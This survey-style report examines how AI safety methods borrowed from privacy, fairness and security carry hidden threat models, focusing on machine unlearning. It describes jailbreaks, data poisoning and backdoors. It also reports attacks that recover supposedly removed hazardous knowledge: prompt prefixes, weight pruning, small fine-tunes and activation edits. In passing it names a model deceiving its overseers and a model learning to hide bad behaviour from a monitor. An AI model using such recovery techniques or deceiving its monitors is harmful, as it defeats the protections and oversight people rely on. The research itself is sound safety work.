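# Borrowed methods in AI safety research and the threat models they carry

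## What a threat model is and how it becomes part of a method

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether the cause is an accident, a user or the system's own behaviour. Many of its methods come from older fields. Work on data privacy produced machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen data from a trained system, and differential privacy, which limits what a system can reveal about any one person. Concept erasure, which makes an attribute such as gender unreadable inside a model, came from research on algorithmic fairness. Adversarial training, red-teaming and anomaly detection came from computer security and the study of attacks on machine learning. Researchers developed each method with a particular opponent in mind and a particular test of whether it worked. When others adopt the method in a new field, they tend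 to keep both, often without restating them.

A few machine learning terms recur in this report. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples (the training data) through the model, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task by training it further, usually much more briefly, on new examples. While a model processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, which researchers can read or alter. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their methods.

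### The parts of a threat model

A *threat model* specifies what a defence protects, who might attack it, what access and budget the attacker has, and what counts as a breach. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) groups assumptions about the attacker into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats the guarantee the defence offers as part of the threat model too. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a road sign marked so that a driverless car misreads it.

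The attacker's aim needs to be stated more carefully than it usually is. Someone attacking a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and may have no interest in causing false alarms over harmless ones, so a defender who counts both errors alike is measuring the wrong thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the aims of attacks on classifiers into three groups: putting a system out of service, making it produce wrong outputs and extracting private information. It adds another aim, getting round the owner's restrictions on use, only for systems that generate text or images.

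An attacker's access to a model can range from black-box to white-box. An attacker with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online chatbot can. An attacker with *white-box access* can read the model's weights and, if they have a copy, change them. Carlini and colleagues define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model, while Vassilev and colleagues list control over the weights as a separate capability. With the weights of an image classifier, an attacker can calculate which change to the pixels will do the most damage. Someone who downloads a language model can do the equivalent with its inputs and can also retrain it, so a defence that passed a "white-box" test in the older, knowledge-only sense may never have been tested against an attacker who edits the model.

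A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the defence. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to keep secret only small, replaceable things such as keys. An *adaptive attacker* uses that knowledge to design an attack against the specific defence. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests against attackers who do not adapt. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven published defences, sets a minimum for any believable threat model: the attacker should know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and be able to query the model.

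The budget is the limit on the attacker's effort. It may cap how far the attacker can change an input or how many queries they can send, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes computing effort. Requiring more effort from the attacker does not always make a defence more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients* counts two defences as equally robust if an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other.

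Without a stated threat model, the claim that a defence works is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the weights. The threat model also determines which attacks count against the defence. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack that exceeds the stated limits may reveal something useful about the defence but does not break it, because its makers never claimed to stop such attacks.

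### What counts as success

A *success criterion* is the test a method must pass before its makers say it works. It is easy to confuse with a threat model because both refer to breaches. The threat model defines which attacks are allowed and what counts as a breach, while the success criterion sets how many breaches are tolerable and how to measure them. One threat model can have several success criteria. For example, Carlini and colleagues give two common measures for an attacker who may alter an image within a fixed budget. One is the model's average loss when the attacker makes the worst change the budget allows, and the other is the average size of the smallest change that produces an error.

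The same criterion can also mean very different things under different threat models. Suppose a system fails on one in a billion randomly chosen inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass. That result is reassuring if failures can only happen by chance, but it offers little reassurance if an attacker can search for a failing input and then use it every time. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this difference to explain why engineers who worry about accidents reason with probabilities, while engineers who worry about attackers reason from the worst case. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines under AI control, concludes that attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

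Every guarantee also has a *unit of protection*, the thing it covers, such as one record in a database, one input to a classifier or one user. The literature rarely has a term for this unit, and it is easy to overlook because a guarantee about one record can sound like a guarantee about the information in that record, which other records may also contain.

### How the assumptions disappear from view

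A simple example of how a threat model becomes part of a method predates machine learning. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a sender who attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. This catches random noise on the line but not deliberate changes, because a person who alters the message can compute and attach a new checksum. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a message authentication code, which mixes a secret key into the computation. A checksum has no key, so relying on one assumes that nobody will deliberately alter the message. The formula doesn't state this assumption, but an engineer who copies the formula also adopts the assumption.

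The definition of the problem is one place where a machine learning method can contain assumptions about the attacker. Research on image classifiers usually defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that the model gets wrong and that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x. This definition assumes that the attacker wants the change to be small, and often that the attacker can edit pixels directly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that counts robustness to attack as a safety problem, points out that these assumptions fit other cases badly. Malware need not resemble any harmless program as long as it evades the detector, and someone trying to get an image past a copyright filter can rotate it.

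The loss function is another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes the attacker into the training objective. For each data point x it introduces a set S of allowed changes, and training then looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label, L the loss and E an average over the data. The inner step finds the most damaging allowed change δ, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Everything the defender believes about the attacker's powers sits in the single symbol S. The unit of protection sits there as well, since the attacker acts on one input at a time. Anyone who reuses the training code receives a ready-made S, and the code will run whether or not S describes the attacker they face.

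Benchmarks then turn the choice of S into a convention. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) records the customary values. The attacker may shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the scale, in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A group that wants to compare its results with earlier ones has to use these values, even if it disagrees with them.

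The pass mark is the last place where a method can contain a hidden threat model, and probably the one that has misled people most. Carlini and colleagues found that most proposed defences against adversarial examples were broken soon after publication, and they trace much of this to weak evaluation. A common mistake was to run existing attacks at their default settings and report success when the attacks failed. Other researchers had tuned those settings against earlier defences, so the test covered only attackers who did not know about the new one. Some defences passed only because they disrupted the gradients, the slope information that many attacks use to find a damaging change. An attacker could still find such changes by another method.

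Simplified threat models can still be useful. Carlini and colleagues call the attacker who can make only small changes highly limited, but defend its use because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A model that withstands small changes may still fail under a harder threat model, so problems arise when researchers apply a method's good results to a new problem without considering the limits on those results.

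In the fairness literature, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They use the term *portability trap* for the failure to see that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace this failure to the value computer science places on reusable code. Machine learning sorts problems by type of task, so the same classification algorithm appears to suit the prediction of reoffending, loan default and poor job performance. Fairness researchers likewise treated a single mathematical definition of fairness as a module they could attach to any classifier. Selbst and colleagues object that each definition rests on assumptions that hold in some settings and fail in others, even between two courts in the same country, and that labelling code "fair" invites people to use it without checking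 those assumptions. They draw a comparison with Madeleine Akrich's anthropological study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Selbst and colleagues were writing about social context. Where there is also an attacker, a hidden assumption that is wrong for the setting creates a further risk, because the attacker can look for it and exploit it.

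### Who the adversary is

AI safety has at least five kinds of adversary. The most familiar is an outside user with black-box access, who typically attacks with a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Someone who has the model's weights, whether published or stolen, can also fine-tune the refusals away. Someone who supplies training data can attack before the model exists through *data poisoning*, which means planting examples to change what the trained model does. One possible result is a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

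The adversary may also be the model itself, or there may be no adversary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, divides risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In *misuse*, the adversary is a person who uses a model for a bad end, such as a hacker who uses it to attack a power station. In *misalignment*, the model pursues ends that its developers did not intend, so it may itself act as the adversary. The paper's example is a model that confidently gives an answer that satisfies its human overseers while knowing that the answer is wrong. The paper uses "knowing" very broadly, to include biases that a model has learned in training and does not try to hide. In a *mistake*, there is no adversary. For example, a model running a power grid overloads a line because it had no information that the line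 needed repair. A fourth category, *structural risks*, covers harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault.

Misuse and misalignment need different defences. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues rely on weight security, refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions to keep dangerous abilities from bad actors. Against misalignment, they try to train a model with the right aims and, in case that fails, treat it as an untrusted insider whose actions need watching. Familiar tools work differently when the model itself may be the threat. A model trained against a monitor's verdicts, for instance, may learn to hide its bad behaviour rather than stop it.

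Progress against one of these adversaries can help another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a powerful system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right, a claim that a method makes a system safer needs to specify the adversary.

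*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks researchers who study accidental failures to state the operating conditions rather than invent an attacker. It also warns that resistance to random corruption is no evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker. Qi and colleagues apply the distinction between accidents and attacks to chatbots. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, but jailbreaks get past it, so whether the training works depends on the threat model. Real cases can fall between the two, as when ordinary users provoke a chatbot for fun.

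### How much of the field now assumes an attacker

Work on attacking, defending or constraining models has grown from under a fifth of AI safety research to more than half, at least at the main conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

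| Subfield of safety research | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work inside | 56% | 33% |
| Attacking, defending and constraining models | 18% | 60% |
| Theory of agents and alignment | 18% | 1% |

The increase is clear enough, but it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The starting figure, 18 per cent of 34 papers, is only about six papers. The 60 per cent combines several of Silva and Oduro's groups, and one of them, "capability control and unlearning", consists entirely of papers on alignment training, meaning training a model to behave as intended. Those papers make up about a third of the combined total over the six years, and many of them may involve no attacker, so attack and defence alone may come to less than half of the field. The starting figure is also artificially low because Silva and Oduro count attacks on image classifiers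 as reliability research, not safety research, although by 2019 there was already enough of this work for Carlini and colleagues to write a guide to its mistakes. Part of the apparent growth therefore comes from researchers extending an existing line of work to language models.

The totals by topic suggest that the adversary that came with the borrowed methods was usually an outside attacker rather than the model itself. Over the six years, Silva and Oduro count 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness, but only 14 on scheming and deception by models and 2 on control, the study of how to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. The count omits preprints and company reports, where more of the work on misaligned models may appear. Automated metrics supply evidence in 94 per cent of the safety papers, so much of that evidence depends on the attacker the benchmark's designers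 assumed.

### Four questions for a borrowed method

Four questions make a method's assumptions explicit again: what does it protect, from whom, in what unit, and what counts as success? Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 protects the correct label of a photograph from someone who can read the weights and shift each pixel by up to 8/255. The unit is one image, and success is a high share of correct labels under the strongest attack available. For a general-purpose language model, even the first question is hard to answer because, as *Position* (2025) observes of adversarial research on such models, their designers had no single well-defined task in mind for a defender to secure.

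Sometimes one term covers two threat models. The NIST glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines machine unlearning as removing the influence of specific training data from a model, and gives two purposes for it, honouring a user's request to delete their records and ridding a model of unwanted capabilities or knowledge. The first protects a person from anyone trying to find out whether the model learned from their data, and what has to be removed is the influence of that person's records. The second protects the public from anyone trying to recover the dangerous knowledge, regardless of which documents the model learned it from.

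## Machine unlearning: what counts as forgotten

### Retraining as the standard

Machine unlearning started as a way to delete records. The term comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which gives three reasons why a system might have to forget. People may want their personal data removed. The operators of a malware detector may find that an attacker has planted examples in its training data. Or a stray record may spoil a service's recommendations. A member of Cao and Yang's lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a quiz show, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. In all these cases somebody can identify the records to delete, and Cao and Yang wanted the system to run afterwards as if those records had never existed.

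The simplest way to make a model forget records is to remove them from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this is slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, needed more than a day to retrain without one planted sample. Cao and Yang avoided retraining by rewriting learning algorithms so that the model depended on its data only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the system subtracts that record's share from each sum and recomputes the model, which took less than a second for Zozzle. This works only for algorithms with a suitable structure, so later researchers have mostly tried to approximate the retrained model with less computation.

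Much of the early demand for machine unlearning came from European law. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still disputed. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, and attackers can sometimes extract details of training records from a model. Retraining without the record is certain to remove its influence, and researchers came to call this the "gold standard".

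### The formal definition

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, turned "as if the record had never existed" into a mathematical condition, building on earlier work by Ginart and colleagues. In a common restatement, D is the training data and S is the *forget set*, the examples that the unlearning method has to remove. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D \ S) is a model trained from scratch on everything except S. U is the unlearning method, which starts from A(D) and adjusts it. The method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D and S and every set R of possible models,

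Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

The condition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data gives a slightly different model each time. R can be any collection of models, such as all those that answer a particular question correctly. The condition requires the unlearned model to fall in R about as often as the retrained one does. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ, normally tiny, allows for rare exceptions. Ignoring δ, the probabilities are equal at ε = 0, and one can exceed the other by up to about 10.5 per cent at ε = 0.1. This way of measuring closeness comes from differential privacy.

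The original version covers a stream of requests, each adding or deleting one record, and the proofs apply to convex models, which are much simpler than neural networks. Neel and colleagues also distinguish a guarantee about the published model from a stronger one about everything the system stores. The guarantee a company needs depends on the attacker, since someone who breaks into the server sees more than a customer does. Neither guarantee alone covers an attacker who has copies of the model from before and after a deletion. Neel and colleagues cite work showing that having both copies may make the deleted record easier to identify, and they add random noise to their own models partly to prevent this.

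### What the definition leaves in place

The method has to remove only what the listed records added. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's training documents teach a dangerous technique, and that a developer has found 100 of them and put those in the forget set. A model retrained without those 100 still learns from the other 900, so it has very probably learned the technique, say in 99 per cent of training runs. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the definition then allows the unlearned model to lack the technique at most 1.1 per cent of the time, so a developer who meets it has in effect guaranteed that the model keeps the technique.

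The usual privacy test, *membership inference*, would not reveal the problem. It is an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data, often from how confidently the model predicts it. The retrained model passes because it was not trained on the 100 documents, and a perfect imitation of it passes too. Training the model to refuse every question about the technique would probably do more for safety, but it would not meet the definition of unlearning, because the retrained model answers those questions.

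### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. They distinguish training, which fits a model to a finite set of examples, from learning, which means doing well on new examples of the same kind. *Untraining* reverses the fit to the examples in S, so its reference model is A(D \ S), as in the definition above. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes the whole pattern that the examples in S illustrate. Its reference model is A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the pattern and S may be only a sample of them. In the example of the dangerous technique, the reference model for untraining is trained with the other 900 documents, and the one for unlearning is trained with none of the 1,000.

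Researchers have not settled on terms. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve "unlearning" for the removal of listed data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". The terms *record deletion* and *capability removal* are clearer. Record deletion makes a model the same as if it had never been trained on the listed examples. Capability removal makes a model unable to do or explain something, regardless of which examples it learned it from.

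How far the two goals diverge depends on what the model has memorised. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score devised by Vitaly Feldman: the probability that a model gives an example's label when the example is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. Suppose one training photograph of a cat is labelled "chair". A model will give that label only if it was trained on that photograph, so the score is high and deleting the record changes the answer. An ordinary cat labelled "cat" scores close to zero, because the model learns the same thing from the other cats. If the forget set contains only ordinary examples, the right way to delete them is to leave the model as it is, whereas removing a capability with the same forget set would need a large change. A hundred typical documents out of a thousand on one subject are probably more like the ordinary cats.

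Triantafillou and colleagues therefore reject membership inference as a test of safety. The attack may find no trace of the forget set in a model that still contains knowledge of the subject, and it might even correctly identify other documents about the subject as training data when they were not in the forget set.

The paper calls its definition of unlearning a sketch and acknowledges several limits. Developers may be unable to list S_full, and a sample does not determine which pattern it represents. A hundred documents about one nerve agent could stand for that agent, for toxicology or for much of chemistry. People who work on large language models often do not control the training data, so their forget set may not have been part of it. Some abilities also have no natural S_full. The paper gives the example of edge detection, which models learn from many different images, and leaves such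 general capabilities out of scope. That is a considerable gap for safety work, since the ability to write working attack software may be more like edge detection than like a fact about one molecule.

Triantafillou and colleagues also argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" leave it unclear whether they refer to the procedure or the result. Both kinds of unlearning start from a list of examples, and removing the list may change nothing, affect only those examples or wipe out a whole concept. They argue that shared definitions are useful even when each paper states its own problem clearly, because they make it easier to compare results and choose suitable tests.

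The history of the field's benchmarks supports that second reply. Yoon and colleagues looked at what four of them measure:

| Benchmark | Compares with a retrained model? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | Probabilities for right and wrong answers that match the retrained model's |
| MUSE | For membership inference, but not for its tests of remembered text and facts | Several criteria, including little overlap with the forgotten text |
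| RWKU | No | Failure to produce the knowledge under many kinds of prompt |
| WMDP | No | Lower accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |

TOFU states its standard clearly, but several later papers used the benchmark without the retrained model and counted wrong answers as forgetting. A method that only blocks answers does well on such a test.

Record deletion can also require more than a test of outputs. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on solutions to mathematical problems written by another company's model. The first company could later make its model refuse the original problems. But if the solutions improved the model's mathematics in general, and retraining without them would undo that improvement, record deletion has to undo it too.

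### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do. The most important for safety is that removing training data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar outputs. Their example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can serve as a gold-standard model for removing Disney's copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, because it was not trained on unlicensed copies of them. Its training data did include people's own photographs in which the character appears, and for the prompt "Mickey Mouse" it produced an image that resembles him, which is enough to refute a guarantee. The example also illustrates how hard S_full is to draw up, since a list of infringing pictures would have left out the photographs.

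Suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing data, because a filter can keep a text from users while the text's influence remains in the weights. This difference matters if a law requires the removal of the data itself.

Another mismatch is that a model's outputs depend on information in the user's prompt as well as on the model itself. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person whose records a developer has removed. If a user types in that person's address and other details, the model may still infer something revealing about the person's health from the records of similar people. Similarly, a user can paste removed knowledge into a prompt and have the model reason with it.

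The remaining two mismatches concern how people use outputs and what else the methods change. An explanation of a single chemical reaction may be harmless by itself but supply the missing step to someone who has the rest of a recipe. Removing or suppressing one topic also often changes answers on others in ways that are hard to predict. These problems would affect almost any attempt to restrict a general-purpose model, so they have little to do with the borrowing. The gap between removing data and controlling outputs does come from the borrowing, because it follows directly from using the retrained model as the standard.

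### Knowledge without a clean boundary

Even a developer who found all 1,000 documents would have to decide where the dangerous material ends. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) think that dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, has no clean boundary. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost a specific security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts, and one that has lost a route to a chemical might find another.

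Bogen and colleagues make the same point with school chemistry. A high-school curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would take away far more than intended. They accept that some data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, can be singled out for removal, but most cases are less clear.

The danger of a piece of knowledge can also depend on who is asking for it. The same details of a software vulnerability can help a security team fix it or an intruder exploit it. Removing those details may even weaken the model's own safeguards, because a model that lacks information about a type of vulnerability may fail to avoid it when writing code. Barez and colleagues therefore see a need to control access according to context, which deletion alone cannot do.

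The argument relies mostly on examples and other people's results, and includes no measurement of how much a model can rebuild. An imperfect boundary might still be worth drawing if it made misuse slower or harder. But the argument does show a problem with S_full as a target. A model trained without any of the 1,000 documents would match the reference for capability removal exactly, yet it would still be dangerous if it could work out the technique from ordinary chemistry. This is likely to matter more as models get better at reasoning.

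### When part of the list is missing

Attackers who plant data try to hide it, so a developer who discovers data poisoning will usually have only a partial list of the bad examples. Cao and Yang listed planted data among the reasons for unlearning, but they described what to do once the operators had identified it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when operators have identified only some of it.

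They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and damaged the training data in two ways. For the poisoning test, they put a tiny white patch in the corner of some images and relabelled all of those images as one class. This created a backdoor that made the classifier misread new images with the patch. For the confusion test, they took two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels on half of the images in each. The poison affected 1 per cent of the training data, or 500 images, while the confusion test needed 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 to show a clear effect. They then gave five unlearning methods a random 10 to 100 per cent of the damaged images as the forget set. One of the methods was full retraining without the forget set. A method succeeded if the classifier correctly labelled new images that had the patch or belonged to the confused classes, without losing accuracy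 elsewhere.

Retraining gave the best result when the forget set contained every poisoned image, but it brought no improvement over the original model when the set contained fewer than 80 per cent of them. Just below 80 per cent, little more than 100 poisoned images remain in a training set of 50,000, enough to keep the backdoor working. Methods that imitate retraining did poorly for the same reason. In the confusion test, the results of retraining improved steadily as the forget set grew.

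One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did much better against the poison. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data, rather than imitating retraining. It removed the backdoor when the forget set held only 10 per cent of the poisoned images. However, it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, and it did not fix the confused classes. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights were disproportionately important to the poison, while the effect of the swapped labels was more spread out, which likely explains the difference. The method may therefore suit narrow backdoors better than broad capabilities.

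The gold standard itself fails in this experiment, so approximating it more closely would not help. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that the inherited criterion is at fault, and not just the methods built to meet it. It used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and language models may behave differently. Its other simplifications mostly favour the defender. The defender gets a random sample of the poison, which is more informative than a list of whatever was easiest to spot, and nobody designed the poison to survive unlearning. A better criterion would still not make the problem easy. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that a short list of poisoned examples may never be enough when the manipulation is subtle and the data are complex.

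### Deletion requests

The retraining standard still suits the problem it came from. Someone who asks a company to delete their data is objecting to the use of particular records, and retraining the model without those records meets the objection. The retrained model may still infer things about the person from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this need not be a problem if the original complaint was a lack of consent and the company obtained the other data properly. Membership inference is also a sensible test here, because the question is whether the model shows signs of having used the record. Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance unlearning's "most viable application", since it involves specific, identifiable data points.

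Meeting the standard is still difficult. Nobody has a reliable way to find every record about one person in a dataset collected from the web, and it is unclear whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures or shots in which they appear in the background. Retraining a model after each deletion also takes a lot of computation. One method, SISA, divides the training data into parts so that a deletion requires retraining only on the affected part, but according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, even this takes too much computation for large language models. Better record-keeping and cheaper computing would ease these difficulties without changing the standard.

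Some people who want to be forgotten are mainly concerned with what strangers can find out about them. Properly retraining a model without their data does not solve their problem if the model can still produce the information. In a 2019 case about Google's search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union found it sufficient for Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU member states, and did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest technical match to that ruling.

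## Machine unlearning: who tries to bring the knowledge back

A privacy attacker usually wants to find out whether the training data included a particular person's record. Fine-tuning the model on that record would be pointless, because the model would then show traces of the record whether or not the developer had used it. A safety attacker wants the model to help with something dangerous and can use any method that works, even one that teaches the model part of the material after unlearning. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune, compress or edit them, and any user can put missing facts in the prompt.

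According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning would ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when an attacker tries to extract the knowledge, in new situations such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. The formal definition from privacy research includes none of these conditions.

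### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The published test, whose initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as its precursors or components, because publishing the dangerous material itself would have helped attackers. To check that this substitute worked, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

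The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. The forget set contains material on the dangerous subject, including the papers behind the biology questions. The retain set stands for everything the model should still know, and in practice consists of Wikipedia articles. RMU draws a random direction u, chooses one layer of the model and trains on the loss

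L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h(t) is the layer's activations for a piece of text t, h₀(t) is the same activations in the original model, and c and α are constants. On dangerous text, this pushes the activations towards a long vector in a random direction, which the later layers cannot interpret. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. The formula contains no retrained model. Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole subject on the basis of a limited sample, which is capability removal and not record deletion.

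On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent. The score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, although scores on its virology and computer security sections fell sharply. Three older methods did worse. One of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which had removed backdoors from image classifiers, left the biology score at 50.2 per cent and cut the MMLU score to 40.7 per cent.

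Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25 per cent, so a score close to that suggests that the model does not know the answers. Li and colleagues took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not appear ignorant simply by refusing. They also tested in two ways whether the knowledge might still be inside the model without affecting its answers. First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. These did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Second, they ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which succeeded against the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

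That conclusion went too far. RMU scrambles the activations on dangerous text, and a probe reads those activations, so it would fail even if the facts were still in the weights. The jailbreak search was also a weak test, because the standard version works poorly with the noise that RMU adds. Still, the tests were reasonable for the attacker Li and colleagues had in mind, a customer who reaches the model through a company's interface. They also found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set undid the protection, but this could not show whether the knowledge had remained in the model, since a model can relearn the material from the forget set.

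### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, gave the attacker white-box access, including the power to change the weights. They also set a stricter criterion, under which unlearning fails if anyone can recover much of the score without teaching the model the material again. They attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and, for comparison, a copy they had trained to refuse the same kinds of hazardous question. The original model scored 64.4 per cent on the biology questions.

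| Attack | Biology score with RMU | Biology score with refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| Adding text before the question | 53.9% | 49.0% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from material the model was supposed to keep, such as general biology, and contained none of the knowledge tested. They reversed about 92 per cent of the drop in the score. Ten passages on other topics cannot teach a model a specialist field, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Every attack in the table left the RMU model with a higher score than the model trained to refuse, which undermines the main argument for unlearning over refusal training.

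A model can recover its score without becoming a useful assistant. When Łucki and colleagues added their text before the questions, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows much heavier retraining. They start with facts that the model has learned and that can't be used to guess one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They apply the unlearning method to all of these facts, then split them at random into two groups, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. If the method erased the facts in V, training on T cannot restore them, because T contains no information about them. If the method only stopped the model from outputting facts of this kind, training on T can reverse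 that, and the model can then give the answers in V as well.

Their definition of removal follows the same idea. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the unlearning method has removed the answer, the weights should show no sign of which year is correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The unit of protection here is a fact, whichever documents contained it. Like Triantafillou and colleagues, Deeb and Roger reject membership inference for this purpose.

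In each run, the attacker trained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Deeb and Roger divided its score by the score of the original model after the same training, and called the result the recovery rate. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was above 88 per cent for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because the scores include correct guesses. If the original model scores 65 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 57 per cent, which is still around four-fifths of the original model's advantage over chance.

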